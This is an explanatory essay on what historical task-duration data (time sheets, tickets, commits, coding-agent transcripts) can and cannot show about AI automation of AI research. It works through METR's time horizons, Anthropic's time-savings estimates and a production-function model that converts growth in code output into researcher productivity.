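# What historical task-duration data can and cannot reveal about AI automation of research work

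## Time logs, tickets and commits, and what they are asked to show

Task-duration data are records of how long pieces of work take people. Software teams have long kept them, mainly to plan releases and bill clients, and teams that build AI systems keep them too, since so much of their work happens in code. More recently, researchers, AI companies and forecasters have used these records, which weren't designed for the purpose, to try to estimate how much AI research work a machine can already do and how much faster people now do the rest.

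AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of making AI systems more capable or safer. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides it into four stages: coming up with ideas and deciding which to test; designing experiments, including writing and debugging the code; running the experiments, sometimes across many machines at once; and analysing the results. Writing and running code produce a lot of data, but deciding what to try often produces none.

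### Four kinds of record

The oldest kind of time log is the time sheet, in which a person writes down at the end of a day or week how many hours went to each project. Some people instead press a button to start and stop a timer. Chan and colleagues propose a tracker that would need no button because it would use AI to classify whatever is on a researcher's screen. Its categories would include ordinary research work, such as monitoring experiments, and working with AI, such as prompting a coding assistant or reviewing its output. They concede that the tracker would struggle to capture time spent thinking about a problem away from the office, and that it could not measure how much mental effort an hour took.

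A ticket, also called an issue, is an entry in a team's shared list of things to fix or build. Someone gives it a title and a description, and the ticketing program records when people open and close it. Some teams also enter an estimate of the hours a job will take and, afterwards, the hours it took. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used tickets from Jira, a common ticketing program, to check a model's guesses about task length against both the developers' estimates and the time they tracked.

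Commits and pull requests come from version control, software that records the history of a body of code. A commit is one saved change, stored with its author, its date and the exact lines added and removed. A pull request is a proposal to bring one or more commits into the main copy of the code. Colleagues review it, and one of them merges it if they are satisfied. These records capture changes to the code precisely but give only a rough picture of the work behind them. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, notes in an analysis of its own staff's work that lines of code vary in difficulty, that people never commit some of what they write, and that the date of a commit may not be the day of the work. Counting pull requests has a similar weakness. Anthropic gives the example of a developer who writes ten in a day with Claude, nine of them small documentation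 updates and one a critical infrastructure change.

The newest kind of record is the transcript of a session with an AI coding agent, a program in which a language model reads files, edits them and runs commands by itself between messages from the user. The transcript holds the user's messages, the agent's actions and the resulting code. It does not include work people do without AI or the checking they do after the session. It also does not show how long the task would have taken without the agent, so METR and Anthropic both have a language model read the transcript and estimate that time.

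### One bug fix, recorded four ways

In an invented example, a researcher notices at 10:00 on a Monday that a model gets suddenly worse whenever its training resumes after a pause, and opens a ticket with an estimate of two hours. Nobody works on it until Wednesday afternoon, when an engineer, Mara, spends an hour reading the code and reproducing the fault. On her half-hour walk home, she realizes that the program resets a counter to zero after a pause, and so returns to the large, rough adjustments meant for the beginning of training.

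At 9:30 on Thursday Mara opens a session with a coding agent and describes the problem. The agent edits the wrong file, and after 20 minutes she gives up and starts a second session, which takes 40 minutes and produces a nine-line fix and a thirty-line test. She starts a trial run, which occupies the machines for four hours while she does something else. Then she spends 20 minutes looking at the results, committing the change and writing a pull request, which she opens at 15:00. On Friday a colleague spends 20 minutes reviewing it and asks for a small revision, which takes her 10 minutes. He merges the change at 16:00. The ticket stays open over the weekend, until someone tidying the list closes it at 10:00 on Monday.

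Mara worked on the bug for three hours. None of the records contains that number.

| Record | What it holds | Time it gives | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | The hours Mara charged to the ticket | 2.5 hours | The walk, the trial results, the revision |
| Ticket | Title, description, two-hour estimate, opening and closing times | 7 days | Which of those hours anyone worked |
| Commits and pull request | About 40 lines of code, review comments, dates | 25 hours from proposal to merge | Everything before Thursday afternoon |
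| Transcripts | Mara's messages, the agent's actions, the code | 50 minutes | Wednesday, the walk, the trial results, the review |

The timer's 2.5 hours is the closest to the time Mara actually worked, though partly by luck. She forgot to start it for an hour of work, but on Wednesday she left it running for half an hour while she talked to someone about another project, so the two mistakes partly cancel. If the team copies timer readings into its tickets, the ticket's "time spent" field will have the same 2.5 hours.

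The 50 minutes comes from the rule METR used for its transcripts. The rule divides the day into ten-minute windows and counts each window in which the user typed at least one message. It misses ten minutes of Mara's hour because she was reading the agent's code from 10:10 to 10:20 and typed nothing. If Mara closed the abandoned session without complaining, a language model that reads each session separately may mistake the failed attempt for a success and count the same repair twice when it estimates how much work the agent saved her.

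The table also mixes two kinds of time. Active time is the hours a person actually worked on a task, which is three hours for Mara, or three hours and 20 minutes including her reviewer's time. Elapsed time is the calendar time from the opening of a task to its closing, including waiting, which here is seven days. The pull request's 25 hours are also elapsed time, but for only one part of the job. AI can shorten active time without changing elapsed time. With a better agent, Mara would have avoided the failed session and saved 20 minutes, but the ticket would still have closed on Monday morning.

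### Three questions that sound like one

People who ask how far AI has automated research may want to know which tasks an AI system can finish alone, how much time it saves on the tasks people still do, or how much faster research as a whole goes. These questions are easy to confuse because the same records are used to answer all three.

The questions depend on the difference between automating a task and assisting with it. AI automates a task when a person hands over the goal and gets back a usable result, so that the person's own active time falls to almost nothing. It assists when the person keeps working on the task but finishes it faster. The agent assisted with Mara's bug, since she found the cause and it wrote the fix. The task would have been automated if the researcher who noticed the fault had passed the ticket straight to an agent and merged what came back.

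The line between automating a task and assisting with it is blurry, because somebody usually has to check the result and because tasks differ in how much of the thinking has been done before they are assigned. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes this range through the stages of a career at the company. A newcomer fixes a broken button that someone else has described. A more experienced engineer gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under load, and chooses the method. The most senior people decide what the team should build next. An agent might automate the first of these jobs but only assist with the last.

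When an AI agent finishes a task alone, there is still a commit and a transcript but hardly any human hours, so there is no current human time to compare with the old one. Researchers therefore often study what AI can do alone through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. People have also been timed on some of these tasks. Chan and colleagues caution that it is unclear how directly benchmark results translate into productivity, given the difficulty of fitting AI into real work.

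A small example shows how much the three answers can differ. Suppose a researcher has a 40-hour week, of which she spends 4 hours making charts, 16 writing code for experiments and 20 on everything else, such as reading, meetings and deciding what to try. Her company gives her an AI system that makes the charts unaided and lets her write the code in 4 hours instead of 16, not counting the time she spends checking its work. The tasks that AI can finish alone made up a tenth of her old week. She is four times as fast at the coding she still does. Her old week's work now takes 24 hours, so she is about 1.7 times as fast overall.

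Suppose each week of preparation leads to an experiment that runs on the company's computers for another week, and she cannot plan the next one until she has seen the result. A full round used to take two weeks. Preparation now takes 24 working hours, or 0.6 of a week, so a round takes 1.6 weeks and research goes 2 ÷ 1.6 = 1.25 times as fast. The speed-up would be larger if she could run several experiments side by side, or if she used the hours saved to design better ones. "A tenth", "four times" and "1.25 times" are all correct figures for the same person using the same AI system, but the fourfold figure greatly overstates how much her research speeds up.

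The wait for the computers holds down the last figure in this example. METR researcher Cotra (2026) argues more generally in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so their labour is only one input to progress. Cotra concludes that if AI doubles the pace of a whole laboratory through its effect on research, it must be speeding up the researchers by much more than that.

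Careful writers also conflate these questions. Anthropic's safety policy once referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one, and the company later acknowledged that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI improves or researchers' productivity. Anthropic now specifies the rate of improvement. A footnote in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that the two differ because doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

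### What depends on the answers

The footnote matters in practice because Anthropic ties commitments on security, monitoring and outside review to that doubling. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company declared the threshold met on November 10, 2026, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models.

Forecasts rest on the same kind of evidence. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, originally predicted the automation of coding from the length of the coding tasks that AI systems could complete. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they had been looking for other methods, partly because it was unclear what task length would amount to full automation, or whether any finite length would. Their favourite replacement was the speed-up that AI gives to software engineers.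 By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, had moved to a forecast that in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, there would likely be AI researchers that a company would choose over the world's best human team working without AI. Within three months the group had drawn on evidence about all three questions, and an estimate of the pace of one whole laboratory had shifted its dates the most.

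There are four main views on how best to make such estimates. Some would time people on a range of tasks, find the task length at which AI systems succeed about half the time (their "time horizon"), and track how it grows. Kwa (2026) argues that if a company's researchers merge several times as much code as they used to, standard economic models put a lower bound on their productivity gain. Others prefer controlled experiments, like those in which METR (2026) randomly chose which of a developer's tasks could involve AI. A fourth group would measure how fast an entire laboratory is progressing rather than individual tasks, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) does.

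People at METR have worked on all four approaches, and they do not all agree. Kwa begins by noting that colleagues there dispute both his modelling assumptions and his conclusion.

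## The case for estimating automation from how long tasks take people

Task duration is an appealing basis for estimating automation because almost all work takes time and most teams already record how long it takes. Fixing a bug and inventing a training method are very different tasks, but both can be measured by the hours a competent person needs. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes human time as a "common currency" for comparing such tasks. If researchers can also express an AI system's ability in hours, they can compare it with the time people spend on a company's tickets and estimate how much of the work the system could do.

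Estimating automation from how long tasks take people only works if longer tasks are generally harder for AI. There are exceptions in both directions. People can tell at a glance how a stack of boxes will fall, which AI systems have often got wrong, while multiplying two forty-digit numbers by hand takes a person a long time and a computer almost none. Within a field such as software, though, a longer task usually involves more steps, so an agent has more chances to make a mistake it doesn't recover from.

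Researchers have used the idea in two ways. METR measures how long tasks can get before an agent working alone fails half the time. Anthropic, and later METR, estimated how much time people save on the tasks they do with AI.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the time horizon because models go from failing nearly everything on an ordinary benchmark to passing nearly everything so quickly that no single benchmark can compare a model from 2019 with one from 2025. The group put together 170 tasks of very different lengths. The shortest take people a few seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. A mid-length task, at 56 minutes, is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. One of the eight-hour tasks is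 to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times as fast. Seven of the 170 are research engineering problems in machine learning, each rated at eight hours.

METR then timed skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, as they did the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. METR defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which is less affected by one very slow person than an ordinary average is. For attempts of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. Researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no usable times. On the longer tasks, the professionals succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts, so requiring an AI system to succeed half the time is a stricter standard than it sounds.

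Next, each AI agent attempts each task about eight times, and a program scores the attempts, which METR counts as passes or failures. Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to the fall:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the agent's chance of success and t is the time the task takes a person. The fit gives h and β for each agent. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and p is one half, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply p falls as t increases.

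If β is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success. An agent with a 16-hour horizon then has even odds on a 16-hour task, one-to-two odds on a 32-hour task, and four-to-one odds (an 80% chance) on a 4-hour task, so its 80% horizon is 4 hours. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizons of real agents were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result.

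In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements that it keeps updating, METR explains that a two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. The figure is often misread as how long an agent can work before it needs help. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times are also for people new to the particular job, who know the field but have never seen the code before, like a contractor on the first day.

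The 50% horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, a model from 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, from early 2025. It doubled about every seven months, and the 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate. Kwa and colleagues trust this trend more than the figure for any one model, because a set of tasks that is too easy or too hard shifts the estimates for all the models together. Even if every measurement were wrong by a factor of ten, they argue, the trend would lead within a decade to agents that can do much of the software work that now takes people days or weeks. A tenfold error equals a little over three doublings, so at seven months each it would move the predicted date by only about two years.

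That robustness helps explain why so many people have relied on the resulting graph. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* mentions a Google DeepMind engineer who said the graph was how many people first encountered the argument that AI will matter a great deal. The AI Futures Project, which has since moved to other evidence, called the graph the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI.

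### Why the scale gives out at about 16 hours

In January 2026, METR (2026) published an enlarged set of tasks, on which horizons had been doubling every 89 days since 2024. That month, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, up from about five. Cotra (2026) admits in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast looked much too conservative within weeks, when METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. But Cotra doesn't take that estimate literally, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model's 80% horizon was only a little over an hour.

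When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Too few of the tasks are long, and when an agent passes nearly all of them, METR has little data for estimating the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. In a March analysis of its modelling, METR (2026) counted about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks in the January set. The other 26 had estimated times, and METR estimates that 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of four of the true time.

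With so little data on long tasks, easy tasks can affect the estimate in strange ways. When METR changed every Opus 4.6 failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes to a success, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the whole curve, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. METR also left out the tasks it had made public, which cut the horizon by 40%, to just over seven hours. Almost all of that drop came from a few machine-learning problems on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those problems.

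Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data without assuming that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They found that difficulty barely rises between two minutes and 30 minutes, and rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold improvements, so part of the early growth in horizons took less improvement in AI than it appeared to. Still, human time predicted difficulty well over most of the range, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth.

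In November 2026, METR published a new round of measurements that includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse at tasks that call for judgment than at coding. For instance, when METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, its staff found none of the tests useful.

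The shortage of long tasks is hard to fix because measuring a time horizon requires tasks with a clear pass or fail, and work that takes a researcher several weeks seldom ends in one. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, it relied mainly on one task, in which agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, and on what Anthropic told it in a questionnaire and an interview.

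### From a horizon to a share of the work

To estimate how much work AI can do, a team has to combine the horizon with a record of its own tasks. Suppose a team's log has 100 tickets that took people 560 hours in total, and its agent has a 16-hour horizon, the top of METR's reliable range. If β is 1, the agent's chance of success on a ticket that takes a person t hours is 1/(1 + t/16).

| Length of ticket | Tickets | Hours in the log | Agent's chance of success | Tickets the agent finishes, on average | Hours in those tickets |
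|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 60 | 60 | 94% | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| 4 hours | 30 | 120 | 80% | 24 | 96 |
| 20 hours | 9 | 180 | 44% | 4 | 80 |
| 200 hours | 1 | 200 | 7% | 0.07 | 15 |
| All | 100 | 560 | | about 85 | about 247 |

The agent can be expected to finish about 85% of the tickets but only 44% of the hours of work. The share of hours is the better guide to how much labour AI could replace. The ten longest tickets account for 380 of the 560 hours, and one of them accounts for 200.

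The estimate also depends heavily on that one ticket. Leaving it out would raise the agent's share of the hours from 44% to 65%. With it included, the share could be anywhere from 42%, if the agent is certain to fail on it, to 77%, if the agent is certain to succeed. The table's 7% chance of success comes from extrapolating the curve to a task nearly seven times as long as the longest METR had when it fitted the curve. Doubling the agent's horizon to 32 hours would raise its share only from 44% to 54%.

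The agent's share of the hours depends heavily on what the 200-hour ticket contains. METR counts work as one task only if people couldn't trivially split it up, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. If the ticket were 200 unrelated one-hour repairs filed under one heading, the agent would have a 94% chance of completing each, and its share of all the hours in the log would rise to 75%. It is unclear how often research can be split this way.

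Someone also has to find out which tickets the agent got wrong. A program scores the attempts in METR's tests, but a team usually has no such program, and the agent may present a bad result as confidently as a good one. The agent succeeds on about four of the nine 20-hour tickets, but somebody has to check all nine. Suppose that checking a ticket takes a tenth of the time that doing it would take, and that failed attempts are worthless. The team then spends 56 hours checking and 313 hours redoing the failures, for a total of 369 hours instead of 560, so it gets through the log about 1.5 times as fast. It would do slightly better not to give the agent the longest ticket, because checking the result would take 20 hours and the agent would save only 15 hours of work on average.

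Checking would take less time if the team knew in advance where the agent was likely to fail. METR's data suggest that a lot of this is predictable in principle. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate therefore partly reflects chance on individual tasks and partly a mix of tasks the agent reliably completes and tasks it reliably fails, but the horizon can't be used to identify which tasks belong to each group.

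A more serious difficulty is that a team's log records the hours of people who know the code, whereas METR's horizons are based on the hours of people who don't. When Kwa and colleagues compared the two on some of METR's pull requests, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times, not the maintainers'. Even at the smallest ratio, an agent with a 16-hour horizon by METR's measure has a horizon of only about 3.2 hours as the team logs time. Its expected share then falls from 85% to 60% of the tickets, and from 44% to 23% of the hours.

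Companies have begun to publish figures for real research work, and these are lower than METR's. Citing OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents at OpenAI now finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. The same agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running finished models). A 50% horizon on this work would be around two to four hours, or less, at a time when METR's tasks could no longer measure the best models reliably.

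Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such data that the popular extrapolations are badly misleading. Naam used an index that combines many benchmarks to estimate METR horizons for the models that OpenAI and Google use. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as on Google's. Those estimates are extrapolations, not METR's measurements, and Naam discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. If the companies' durations reflect how long experienced staff take, the gap that Kwa and colleagues found between contractors and maintainers could also explain a good part of the difference. But METR itself cautions that its tasks are much cleaner than real work, and applying its horizons directly to a research team's tickets would very probably overestimate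 what AI can finish alone.

### Time savings estimated from conversations

Most people use AI by working with it, and a horizon doesn't measure how much time that saves them. In November 2025 Anthropic tried to estimate this from 100,000 conversations on Claude.ai, its public chat service. For each conversation, Claude estimated how long a professional would have needed for the task without AI and how long the person took with it. The estimated time without AI averaged about 90 minutes, and the estimated saving was about 80%.

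A saving of 80% means the task took a fifth of the time, so the time savings factor (the estimated time without AI divided by the time with it) is 5. Claude estimated savings of about 95% for compiling information from reports but only 20% for checking diagnostic images, perhaps because experts already do that quickly. Curriculum planning had among the largest savings, with users finishing in 11 minutes work that Claude estimated would have taken four and a half hours without AI.

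The method's advantages are that it covers work people chose to do, across many occupations, and is easy to repeat as models change. Anthropic also found that rewording the question hardly changed the estimates. Because consistent estimates can still be wrong, the company tested Claude on 1,000 Jira tickets from open-source software projects. For each ticket, developers had recorded both an estimate and the time they actually spent.

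Claude saw only each ticket's title and description, while the developers knew the code and had seen how long similar jobs took. Anthropic measured how well the estimates ranked the tickets by how long they took, using a rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for one no better than chance. Claude scored 0.44 and the developers scored 0.50, so Claude did almost as well with much less information, though neither score is very high. The developers were clearly ahead, at 0.67 to 0.46, on another measure that takes into account the sizes of the estimates as well as their order.

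Claude also overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones. In a log like the one above, it would therefore underestimate the long tickets that account for most of the hours. Showing Claude ten tickets with their true times hardly helped. Its ranking of tickets by length got slightly worse, while its estimates of the lengths themselves got slightly better.

The Jira test covers only half of the calculation because it doesn't measure the time people spent with AI. Claude has access to the conversation but not to what the user did afterward. Suppose someone finishes a 90-minute task in an 18-minute conversation, then spends another 18 minutes correcting the result. Counting the corrections reduces the time saved from 80% to 60% and the speedup from a factor of 5 to 2.5. Anthropic acknowledges this and notes that controlled experiments have usually found smaller savings, from 56% down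 to a net loss of time, though often with older models.

Anthropic used these savings to estimate an effect on the whole US economy. It took a standard government list of the tasks in each occupation and had Claude estimate what share of working time each task takes up. It then multiplied each share by the logarithm of the time savings factor, counting tasks that never appeared in the conversations as no gain. Finally, it added up the results, giving more weight to occupations that account for more of the country's wages. If everyone adopted current AI systems over ten years, labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8% a year, which would double the country's average growth rate since 2019.

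Claude estimates that programmers, for example, spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code. If AI makes that part five times as fast and nothing else changes, a programmer can do her usual week's work in 18% less time, which makes her about 1.2 times as productive. Anthropic's formula gives about 1.45 because it assumes, in effect, that she still spends 23% of her time on code, that she produces five times as much of it, and that the extra code is worth having. Critics of adding up tasks dispute that last assumption, among other things. Anthropic presents the 1.8% figure as an exercise, not a forecast. The calculation also leaves out any effect of AI on the pace of research itself, so it can't be used to estimate how fast AI development will go.

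### METR's study of its own transcripts

The same approach is more informative about research when the transcripts come from researchers. In February 2026, METR applied it to 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff had produced the month before with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. METR did this partly because its controlled experiments had become more expensive as developers lost more by working without AI.

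One language model shortened each transcript but kept the code changes. A second model estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the same successful output. METR told it to exclude work the user had rejected or abandoned, time spent setting up agents, and time spent fixing silly bugs that only the agent would have introduced. METR then divided this estimate by the time spent with AI, measured using its ten-minute windows, to get a time savings factor for each person on each day.

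The factors ranged from about 1.5 for one staff member to about 13 for another. The person with the highest factor ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one, so ten minutes of that person's attention could move several tasks forward. METR can't say whether this caused the high factor, though its author suspects that it helped. If so, experiments that give people one task at a time may miss some of what AI can do for them.

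METR checked the judge against 34 human estimates. Four members of staff estimated how long 26 of their own sessions would have taken without AI, and one estimated another eight from the finished pull requests and issues. On average the judge came within a factor of two or three of these figures. The correlation was 0.83, compared with 0.46 on the same measure for Claude with the Jira tickets. The two results aren't directly comparable, because METR's judge saw a summary of each session and the changes to the code, while Claude had only a title and a description. METR also compared the judge's estimates with people's guesses rather than recorded hours, and Anthropic's test had shown that developers' guesses can be far from the time a job takes.

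The study's author calls the factors a "soft upper bound" on how much more productive the seven people became. Several known errors push the factors up. The judge usually gave longer times than the humans did, partly because it counted a session as a success whenever the user left without complaining. It also estimated times for a generic experienced engineer, while people tend to do the jobs they are especially quick at. When METR asked several of the staff how much faster Claude Code had made them on a particular day's tasks, every answer was below the factor the method had produced.

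The transcripts also leave out the rest of the day. If a researcher spends four hours coding with an agent at a factor of 4 and another four hours in meetings, the day's output would have taken 20 hours without AI, so the factor for the whole day is 2.5. The bound is soft because somebody who saved even more time on writing or reading, with a chat program that leaves no coding transcript, could have a higher factor for the day than for the code. The author thinks this unlikely for these seven people.

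The largest adjustment may be for work that nobody would have done without AI. Of the eight pull requests that one person assessed, three and a half fell into this category, and they made up about 47% of the estimated time to do the work by hand. The author calls these "Cadillac tasks", which take a long time by hand and are nice to have but not worth much. If an agent takes an hour to build a dashboard that would have taken two days by hand, it adds two days to the top of the fraction, even if the researcher looks at the dashboard only once. Given errors of this size, the author would use the method to distinguish between speedups of 1, 10 and 100 times, but not between 3 and 5.

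## The case for inferring productivity from the amount of code produced

Every estimate of time savings depends on how long the task would have taken without AI, which nobody recorded. Counting merged code avoids this problem because version control holds the same kind of record for 2022 as for 2026. A company can compare what its engineers produced before and after they had coding agents, without a person or a language model having to guess how long the work would have taken.

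Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, defends line counts, which many programmers distrust, on the grounds that working code used to be slow to produce. He says that 200 lines of tested, production-ready code was an extremely good day, and 50 or 60 was more usual. If agents let the same person produce a thousand lines a day of equal quality, that is a real gain. Most of the dispute is over whether the quality is equal and how much research benefits from extra code.

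### Anthropic's eightfold increase

Most of this debate is about a figure from *When AI builds itself*, in which Anthropic reports the lines of code merged per engineer per day. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much as in 2024. The introduction gives the baseline as 2021–2025, which is probably a slip or loose wording, since output was already climbing in 2025. Output was flat from 2021 to 2024, so using any of those years as the baseline gives about the same result. "Typical" is also loose. Kwa notes that the figure is an average, total code divided by the number of contributors, so a few very prolific people could raise it a lot.

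Anthropic warns that the figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. It adds that it doesn't reward staff for the number of lines they write, so they have less reason to inflate the count.

The timing suggests that AI caused most of the increase. Output per engineer began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code itself instead of suggesting snippets to copy and paste, and rose faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. It was 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a few per cent before February 2025.

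The average amount of code per person can also change because the group being averaged changes. Anthropic divides by the number of people who contributed any code in the previous twelve months. If salespeople start making small changes to the code, the average falls, and if occasional contributors stop, it rises. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this by following the same employees over time, and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that the study drew on employment records, logs of AI use, measures of output, calendars, surveys and 17 long interviews. Engineers were submitting five times as much code per person as they had six months earlier.

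Comparing people with their earlier selves rules out changes in hiring as the explanation. People may still have taken up the tools when they had a project that suited them, or they may have become more productive anyway as they learned the job, but neither effect seems large enough to account for a fivefold rise in six months.

Researchers outside the AI companies can study the same question in public code. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) explains that earlier work by the analytics firm GitClear compared code from before and after the arrival of Copilot, an early coding assistant, because it had no better way to tell which code AI had written. Coding agents leave traces in commits and pull requests, so researchers can now compare projects that use agents with projects that don't. Neither design is an experiment, so a difference in output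 may not be due to AI. Other things changed between the two periods, and busy, well-run projects may be the first to adopt agents.

The unit counted also matters. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) compared pull requests by agents with pull requests by people on GitHub. The agents' pull requests tended to be smaller and more local. The biggest difference was in the number of commits. If you draw one pull request of each kind at random, the chance that the human one has more commits is 54 percentage points higher than the chance that it has fewer. A project that switched to agents could therefore open many more pull requests without changing much more code. Anthropic's count of lines avoids this problem, though it has others.

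### From eight times the code to 2.8 times the research

Eight times as much code isn't eight times as much research, since researchers also have to think, write, run experiments and talk to each other. Kwa's contribution is a way to convert one into the other. It uses a production function, which is a formula for how much output a given amount of each input yields. Kwa has two inputs, code (C) and everything else (N), and begins with the most common formula, called Cobb-Douglas:

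Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

Y is the value of the research, and β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If code output rises by a factor of M and everything else stays the same, research output rises by a factor of

U = M^β

Kwa sets β at 0.5, so each doubling of code alone adds 41% to the value of the research. An eightfold increase in code (M = 8) is three doublings, which gives a researcher uplift, U, of the square root of 8, or 2.83. This means AI is worth as much to these researchers as working without AI but 2.83 times as fast at everything they do, including meetings and thinking.

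Anthropic's calculation for the whole economy has the same form, with Claude's estimates of time savings in place of a count of code.

Cobb-Douglas also assumes that people keep spending the same share of their time on coding when it gets faster, but they might not. If code is a good replacement for other work, a researcher should shift more of her week to coding, for example by running twenty variants of an experiment instead of thinking hard about which one to run. If code is only useful together with careful thought, she should spend a smaller share of her week on coding and use the hours she saves to think.

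The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how far the best mix of two things shifts when one of them gets cheaper. At σ = 1, the Cobb-Douglas case, making code 10% cheaper relative to other work raises the ratio of code to other work by about 10%. At σ = 0, the mix never changes. Kwa gives left and right shoes as an example of low elasticity, and butter and margarine as an example of high elasticity.

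Nobody knows σ for AI research, so Kwa replaces Cobb-Douglas with a more general formula that allows any constant value of it (known as CES, for constant elasticity of substitution). Let g be the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding. If researchers divide their time in the best way both before and after AI, then

U = [β g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1)) and M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Given M, β and σ, these two equations determine g and U. The table applies Kwa's results to a researcher with a 40-hour week who used to spend 20 hours of it coding.

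| Elasticity σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Hours now spent coding | Hours on everything else | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 1.4 | 38.6 | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 6.9 | 33.1 | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 20 | 20 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 33.1 | 6.9 | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 38 | 2 | 3.07 |

In every row she produces as much code as she could have written by hand in 160 hours. At σ = 0.5 she does this in less than a day, which requires a very large speed-up, and spends the rest of the week on other work. At σ = 2 she spends most of the week coding, so a much smaller speed-up is enough. The uplift is nearly the same in both cases.

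### Why the elasticity hardly matters, and why β does

Kwa explains this by working out how U changes when σ moves a little away from 1:

Δ ln U ≈ β(1 − β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

The two terms in the bracket have opposite effects on U. The first term reflects that when code is a better substitute for other work, a researcher gains more from any given speed-up, because she can move hours into coding. The second reflects that if she has moved hours into coding, part of the extra code came from those hours, so the speed-up itself must have been smaller. The two terms cancel when ln M is 2, or when M is e², about 7.39. Anthropic's value of M, 8, is close to this, so the bracket is only 0.08 and U changes by about 2% for each unit of σ.

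This is why Kwa would rather know how much code people produce than how much faster they write it. If Kwa knew only that an hour of coding now yields eight times as much code, elasticities from 0.5 to 2 would give uplifts from 2.2 to 4.5. Knowing instead that people produce eight times as much code in total would narrow that range to 2.75 to 2.91.

The narrowness of this range is also partly luck, and the range will widen if output keeps growing. If output doubled once more, to 16 times the baseline, the same elasticities would give uplifts from 3.2 to 4.9. Kwa's method works best at about the amount of code that Anthropic was producing in mid-2026.

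The eightfold figure also limits what σ can be. Suppose research needed code and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding took no time, the researcher could only move her 20 coding hours to other work. That would double her other work, so she could use only twice as much code. In general, code output could rise by a factor of at most 1/(1 − β), which is 2 when β is 0.5, so an eightfold rise would be impossible.

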